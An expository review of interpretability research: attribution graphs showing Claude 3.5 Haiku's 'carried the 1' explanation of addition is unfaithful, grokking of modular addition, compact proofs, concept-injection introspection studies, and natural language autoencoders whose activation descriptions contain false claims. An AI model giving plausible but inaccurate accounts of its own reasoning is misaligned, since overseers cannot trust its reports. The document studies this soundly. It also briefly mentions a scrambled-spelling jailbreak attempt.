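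One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. These labels are loose, since 36 + 60 is 96. Another path computed the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed a feature for that pair of endings, which fed a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer, 95, since the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.

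The feature for the pair "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries and can't go straight from the two numbers to their sum. Suppose a single unit had to switch on whenever two numbers add up to 5. The unit adds up its inputs, so its total for a + b is g(a) + h(b), where g and h are the contributions of the two numbers, and it switches on if the total is above zero. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

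g(1) + h(4) > 0 and g(2) + h(3) > 0.

Adding these together gives g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3), which is above zero. The same four terms make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be above zero, and the unit would wrongly switch on for a sum of 4 or 6. An intermediate layer of table entries avoids this problem, much as the two internal units made XOR possible.

### "Carried the 1"

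Lindsey and colleagues first asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. They also traced the sum in this conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, so asking in words had not made the model switch to the schoolbook method.

Part of the reply matches what the researchers found, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But they found no step that carries a one. The reply is plausible, because carrying does give 95, but it isn't a faithful account of how the model got the answer.

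Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. Training on sums adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely, by whatever internal route achieves that. Training on people's explanations of sums makes similar explanations more likely, and people usually explain addition by carrying. Neither process compares the explanation with the activations that produced the answer. In MYCIN, by contrast, the same stored rule produced both the conclusion and the English sentence about it.

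Researchers have since trained models to give better reports of their internal states, so this gap isn't inevitable. The model in the example also did the sum without writing anything down. When a model writes out its working before it answers, the written steps can affect the result.

### More features than units

Researchers could not find these paths by inspecting the model's units one at a time, because of superposition. Two units are enough to show how a network can represent more features than it has units. Suppose they have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

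- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the two values by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with 0.

| Features present | Values of the two units | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
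| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present at a time, the network can read it perfectly. With two, the readings identify the right features but at half strength, and with all three the information disappears. Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at once. But a single unit is ambiguous, since a value of −0.5 in the first unit could mean B or C.

### A stand-in for the model

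To separate the features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's feedforward layers. Training penalised this network for differing from the original layers and for having many features active at once, so on average only 235 were active for each token. People can label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. The researchers call the model with these substitute parts a replacement model.

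The imitation was imperfect, with an average reconstruction error for Haiku of 21.7% relative to the size of the original values. The researchers also built a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in about half the cases, although the test was demanding because it excluded tokens that the original model could easily predict.

The replacement model is the kind of stand-in that Rudin warned about, since it might produce the right outputs by different steps. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes an analogy about Copenhagen and may strengthen its representation of the city from layer to layer. The replacement model collapses these steps into features in its first layer. That makes the explanation shorter and easier to follow, but it removes steps that the original may have taken.

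For any single prompt, the researchers can make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. They measure how far the replacement's values differ from the original's at each layer and add the differences back as fixed numbers, called error nodes. They also copy the original's attention patterns. The match depends partly on the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features, error nodes and input tokens influence one another and the output. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by a connection weight. For example, a feature with activity 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the feature at the other end. The sum of the contributions to a feature determines whether it switches on.

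Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group similar features by hand, so the simple paths for 36 + 59 summarise a much larger graph.

The labels are unusually reliable for addition, because the researchers could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These recordings revealed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had mistaken a feature for "6 and 9" for one that represents sums ending in 5. For most of what a language model does, there is no complete list of cases to check the labels against.

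### Changing the features to test the account

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of a group of features and observed the effect on the other features and the answer.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for "6 and 9" and for a sum ending in 5 also weakened, and the model confidently answered 98. That answer would be consistent with using 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that using 6 twice would give. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

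The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying either, since the schoolbook method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The features for rough size are better evidence against carrying. Those features, including the ones for a sum near 92, stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. If the model had been carrying a one from 6 + 9, disrupting that step should have affected the size of the sum as well.

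The model used the same table entry on texts that contain no explicit sum. In one academic reference, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as their account implied.

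These tests have weaknesses. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so they would have missed any effect that works by changing those patterns. They also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Some predictions were almost bound to succeed, because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights used to draw the graph. Results further down the chain, such as the change in the answer, are the informative ones.

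### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one case where the method failed, a user disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

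The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular parts of a text. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but omitted the crucial step of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

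The replacement model also becomes less accurate over longer chains. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the replacement and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences grew considerably over later layers, even though the error nodes had made the two models match exactly before the change. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such replacement models as an open problem.

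So the researchers can't completely rule out a carrying step in the part they haven't explained. But their evidence shows that the model uses other paths and that these affect the answer, so the model's own explanation is at best seriously incomplete.

### A network that adds on a circle

In the earlier paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained a much simpler case far more fully, a one-layer transformer that only added numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17 (130 − 113).

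The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. The network had started to build a general method long before the jump, and its accuracy on new pairs rose only as it discarded what it had memorised.

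The general method places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn past the previous one. With k = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°, the position of 17.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it can't simply add the angles. Instead, its attention and feedforward layers combine them according to the rule

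cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a matching rule for the sine. The output layer then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the weight of each frequency. For the correct answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The table compares three candidate answers to 60 + 70, giving all frequencies a weight of 1 for simplicity.

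| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why the network uses several frequencies. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 9 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 17, but its score is much lower at other frequencies. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer can score 1 at any of these frequencies, so the formula always gives the correct sum.

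The formula is thus an exact method of addition, but only an approximate description of the network. With five fitted weights, it accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each pair of numbers and each possible answer. Of the 512 feedforward units, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units with the expressions, the error measure used in training rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

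Replacing all the output scores with the formula improved the network, lowering the error measure from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests that the unexplained 5% is mostly noise for addition. But that noise is part of what the network computes, so a description that omits it is only approximate, even if it adds more reliably.

This network was easier to study than Haiku because it had one task and apparently one method, and the researchers could test every input. Even so, they report that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

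### Later work on clocks

Other networks learn modular addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract method common to the variants. It cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, and that simple networks without attention use as many frequencies as possible, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

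*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the circular method's trigonometric rules also appear in an image-generating network that takes pictures of numbers and produces a picture of their sum.

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the network it studied turned modular multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶, which is 1. The network only has to add the exponents 2 and 4, which it can do on a circle. Multiplication had seemed messier than addition because networks that learned it appeared to use all frequencies at once. The paper attributes this to analysing them with a tool suited to addition. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few clear frequencies appeared.

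### Do language models use clocks too?

In earlier work, Nikankin and colleagues examined individual units in language models and concluded that the models add with a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that each favour certain answers. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for Haiku support this conclusion and also show how the rules are connected.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at about the same time as the Anthropic team, proposed a mechanism closer to that of Nanda's network. They found that language models represent a number by its overall size and by its position on several circles, including one with 10 positions and one with 100. On the circle of 10, the last digit of 36 is at 216° and that of 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same point on the circle as 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. The models retained most of their ability to add when the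 researchers kept only the size and the circles.

The last digit comes out the same whether the model looks it up in a table or adds angles, so the accounts may partly describe the same process in different terms. Ameisen and colleagues regard the accounts as complementary, but they found features that the circles don't explain, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. They also concede that some of their own less important features may be artefacts of the circular representation. The dispute does little to support Haiku's explanation, because in all three accounts the model computes several partial results in parallel and combines them at the end.

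### From explanation to guarantee

An explanation can account for 95% of the variation in a network's outputs without guaranteeing how often the network is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how to turn an explanation into such a guarantee. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

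The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so a number that is 10 larger than another gets over 200,000 times as much, and the output is almost entirely a copy of it.

This explanation lets researchers check the networks without trying every input. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on all the relevant simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, and use the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

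| Proof | Knowledge of the network used | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Its separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs every input and shows that the networks are 99.92% accurate on average. The lower figures reflect gaps in the explanation. Among shorter proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of explanations, because an explanation has to be both accurate and simple to yield a strong guarantee from a short calculation.

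A proof that assumes the worst may have to allow for a much larger error than is typical, because small errors can add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which changes a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. Unless someone shows that the effects cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Errors that pass through several components can grow even faster. If each of four components in sequence could enlarge an incoming error tenfold, a proof would have to allow for a 10,000-fold increase.

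Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the tables of weights that together determine attention. The combined error was small in practice, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Estimating the typical error instead of the worst one could avoid the problem, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

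Their networks had a single attention layer and no feedforward layers. A proof of this kind for a model like Haiku would have to allow for the worst possible effect of each layer's unexplained error on the next layer.

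## Language models asked to report on their own internal states

Researchers could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying a one was wrong because they had traced how it did the addition. For most other tasks nobody has such a trace, so a model's description of its own workings is hard to check. Researchers have therefore designed experiments where they know something about a model's internal state and can judge whether its description is correct. These experiments give some idea of how accurately a network with distributed representations can describe itself, and whether it does so better than an outside observer.

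Before chatbots were common, some researchers wanted to build self-explanation into networks. In 2020, Daniel Elton proposed self-explaining AI, in which a network gives an explanation with each decision and states its confidence in both. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind proposed Causal Self-Talk, which trains a system to build a causal model of itself. More recent experiments mostly question general-purpose language models.

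### Injecting a concept

One way to check a self-report is to change something inside the model and ask whether it can tell. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, calls this concept injection. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it replies.
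2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for bread. The result is a list of numbers that represents bread, called a concept vector.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at the same layer.
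5. Compare the answers with those from trials in which nothing was added.

This example uses three activations, though real layers have thousands. If the activations are (3, 1, 2) for bread and (1, 1, 1) on average, the concept vector is the difference, (2, 0, 1). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (4, 0, 2), which would change activations of (0, 4, 1) to (4, 4, 3).

The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't use it to detect one. But an injection also makes the model more likely to mention the injected concept, and a model that has already written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own reply that something is wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly and stayed coherent.

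Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't push the model towards saying yes to unrelated questions to which the answer was no, so the reports weren't just the result of a general bias towards yes.

Most trials failed. When the injection was weak, the model usually denied that there was one, and sometimes the denial mentioned the injected concept. With "ocean" injected, one reply reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the model's replies no longer answered the question. With "vegetables" injected, one reply was that fruits and vegetables were good for the model.

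Even the successful replies contained many claims that nobody could check. The model might say that the thought felt intrusive or artificial, but the experiment only tests whether there was an injection and what it was about.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on a model's internal state and still be false. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, which was reasonable because the researchers had written it. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations but was wrong about where the word had come from.

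### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
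| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages leave out incoherent replies. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but there were few control trials. A model that raised a false alarm 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of raising none in 30 trials.

Both models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept, and their wrong guesses had little to do with it. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both, making up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

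Three further experiments also distinguished noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald placed the injected word in the conversation as a clue, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of noticing by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it noticed the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the reply than wrong guesses, after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12.

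Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess what it is. They attribute a correct guess mainly to the injection, which is still pushing the model towards the correct word.

Some of the "yes" answers may not reflect detection. With one injection setting, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting it answered yes more often when asked about an injection into itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

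Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sign of access to content in a smaller Qwen model. They injected one of nine concepts into the model and measured how much information its answers gave about which one it was. The answers gave 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Identifying the concept correctly every time would give about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this result doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed towards saying it.

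### Why the usual answer is no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Google's Gemma 3 model that produce these reports. They found features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers soon after the injection. The carriers suppress the gates, which makes "yes" more likely.

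Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates. The signal that reaches the gates can therefore indicate that something has changed without indicating what. The model names the concept mostly through separate, later layers. This supports the distinction that Lederman and Mahowald drew from behaviour, although the evidence comes from a different model.

Macar and colleagues also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the model takes a single weighted sum of the injected vector and answers yes when the sum is above some positive threshold. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of the sum, so this rule could never detect both a vector and its opposite. They injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. Among pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, it detected both vectors in 23.3% of cases.

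A model's ability to report injections depends on its training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not help distinguish the two. Another model, OLMo, first gave useful answers after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

Assistant training can also suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A commercial model's report that it detected nothing is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was there.

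A correct report of an injection may also show only that the model detected something unusual, since in the usual experiment the activations are altered in exactly the trials where something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell ordinary trials from injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

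Singh and colleagues compare this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The printed sentence might always be correct, but the rule wouldn't need to represent its own state as such. A detector like that could still help spot tampering, but it wouldn't tell a user why the model gave a particular answer. A model that noticed every injection could still incorrectly describe how it adds numbers.

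### Training a model to describe its features

Lindsey's models had no special training for the task. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about their internal workings:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- Would the output change if researchers replaced some activations with those from another text, for instance by copying activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of"?
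- Would the output change without a certain part of the input, such as a hint?

Existing interpretability tools can be used to answer all three questions, so Li and colleagues used those answers as training examples. For the question about features, they put the numbers that define a feature into the explaining model's input in place of a word and trained the model to produce a description such as "city names".

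The researchers tested several models, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, as explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. A judging model scored how closely each description matched a reference description. A second score measured how well the description predicted the activity of complete activation patterns, which were not used in training. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction of activity |
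|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model being explained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training greatly improved the model's descriptions of individual features, which were much better than descriptions copied from a similar feature. The judge could award partial marks and agreed with people about 81% of the time, so a score of 76.2 doesn't mean that 76% of the descriptions were exact.

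The reference descriptions were also approximate. When Li and colleagues used them to predict the activity of individual features, the reference descriptions scored 43.3, slightly below the trained model's own descriptions, which scored 45.1. A model could therefore match every reference description and still explain its features only approximately.

The model described itself better than the unrelated model described it on both measures. It also did much better than its larger relative on complete activation patterns. But its predecessor did about equally well, which suggests that similarity to the model being explained matters more than being the same model. Strictly speaking, the first row of the table also shows one model explaining another, because Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model and kept the original fixed.

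### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain its own behaviour also changes the model, so by the end of training, the examples may describe behaviour it no longer has. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the trained model's explanations fit its old behaviour or its new behaviour.

Researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and asked how its choice would change without the suggestion. They trained it on examples made by running the original model with and without each suggestion. They also penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers during training, but those answers still changed slightly.

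Suppose the original model chose A with the suggestion and B without it. The correct explanation was that removing the suggestion would change its choice to B. If the trained model chooses B either way, the correct explanation is that removing the suggestion would change nothing. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases. The match rate was 82% for moral judgements about stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

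This happened even though every training explanation described the original model. Without the penalty, the model's ordinary behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to reuse the computation behind its answers when it explains them. To test this, they copied activations between pairs of questions at many places in the network and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Training seems to have linked answers and explanations, though more loosely than MYCIN did by design.

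These explanations describe how the answer would change if one part of the input were missing, but not the steps between the input and the answer. A researcher can easily check them by removing that part and running the model again.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Both kinds of training need examples with known answers, and nobody has a list of correct descriptions for most activation patterns. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activations from the description. Their method uses two modified copies of the language model they want to explain:

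1. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one position in a text and writes a description of them.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers.
3. Software compares these numbers with the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the difference smaller.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

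The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the mean and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the mean produced an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The trained systems for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that influence its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, most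 often to "mouse" or "house".

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The descriptions also contain false statements. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for neighbouring words.

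The method permits these errors because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the score compares lists of numbers and does not check the description's claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the effect of this on activations from 40 conversations. Descriptions picked out the right activation from all 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. But the true description scored better than a fluent version containing one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. The falsified versions also picked out the right activation in 95% of cases.

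Similarly, the description "the tall man in the red coat, called Paul" may identify the right man in a crowd of 40 even if his name is Peter.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to making the reconstructor give a single best guess. Suppose one description implies that a number is −1 or 1, with equal probability, and another implies that it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the score can't distinguish the two descriptions, although they make different claims. Lek and colleagues instead base the reward on the whole distribution of activations that a description implies. In tests on three model families, this slowed the growth of false claims during training and kept the benefits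 of the original method.

Even a completely true description would cover only the activations at one layer and one position. It wouldn't show how earlier layers produced those activations or which parts of them later layers use.

### How much fits into 200 words

A rough calculation shows why a short report cannot be a complete record of a network's state. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that one layer has 8,192 activations for each word and that the computer stores each in 16 bits. Together they take up

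8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits.

A report of 200 words, each from a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ words, can carry at most

200 × 17 = 3,400 bits.

That is less than 3% of the total, which means many different states must share the same report. Recording every possible state without loss would take at least 7,711 words, even for one layer at one position.

In practice, activations vary much less than this calculation allows, because the network's weights and the preceding text determine them. Anyone who has both can recompute every activation. If the preceding text is 200 words or fewer, a report could quote it in full. Together with the weights, the quoted text would be a complete record of the activations, but it would not explain them.

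Training can push descriptions toward quoting the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a verbalizer that received activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. Much of a good score may therefore come from quotation, although other tests in the study suggested this was not yet a serious problem.

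An incomplete report can still contain everything relevant to a particular question, provided that someone has chosen the question. One bit is enough to report whether a hint changed the model's answer. For the lending network, the explanation "good income and good credit history" is only a few words long, but those two conditions guarantee approval.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider?

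Researchers say that a system has privileged access if it can describe itself better than an outside observer with the same evidence of its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by measuring whether a model's explanation helps others predict what the model will do next.

In one task, a language model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. The predictor makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. Mayne and colleagues calculate

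gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Each model's own explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was more capable. The researchers take this difference as evidence of privileged access.

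But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, whereas MYCIN could not have cited a rule and then ignored it in the next case.

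Singh and colleagues describe other evidence from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two models to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training data included example choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Extra training in accurate reporting raised these correlations to about 0.75 for new types of choice. Models without the original training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The trained models might still have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, without examining how they made each choice.

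In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that some fairly small models showed no privileged access to their own knowledge of language. In a second paper, they proposed a stricter test, in which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Singh and colleagues found that an apparent success can fail such a test. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer followed the text's meaning, the language models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

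They make a different objection to the results of Li and colleagues. A model can read its own activations easily because they are already in the form that its layers use, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. Li and colleagues' figures support this. The larger Llama model scored 63.9 when it had to learn the translation from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation separately. On complete activation patterns, the same step raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8. The predecessor model's success also fits this explanation, since its activations are probably similar to those of the model it explained.

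*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. Concept injection experiments are evidence against this as a general claim, because the models' reports changed when researchers altered only the activations. But the models rarely reported more than that something was unusual, which is far less than a user asking for an explanation wants to know.

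An advantage that comes from a shared form of representation is still useful, whether or not it deserves to be called introspection. Its size depends on how much access outsiders have to the model. If they can only read the model's answers, they may learn something new from its explanations, as Mayne and colleagues found. If they have a copy of the model, they can often do without the explanation. To learn whether a hint affected an answer, they can delete the hint and run the copy again, which takes about as much computation as asking the model and doesn't rely on its account. Questions about what an activation represents have no such simple check, and a model trained to describe its own activations may be among the best tools available, though a closely related model could do about equally well.

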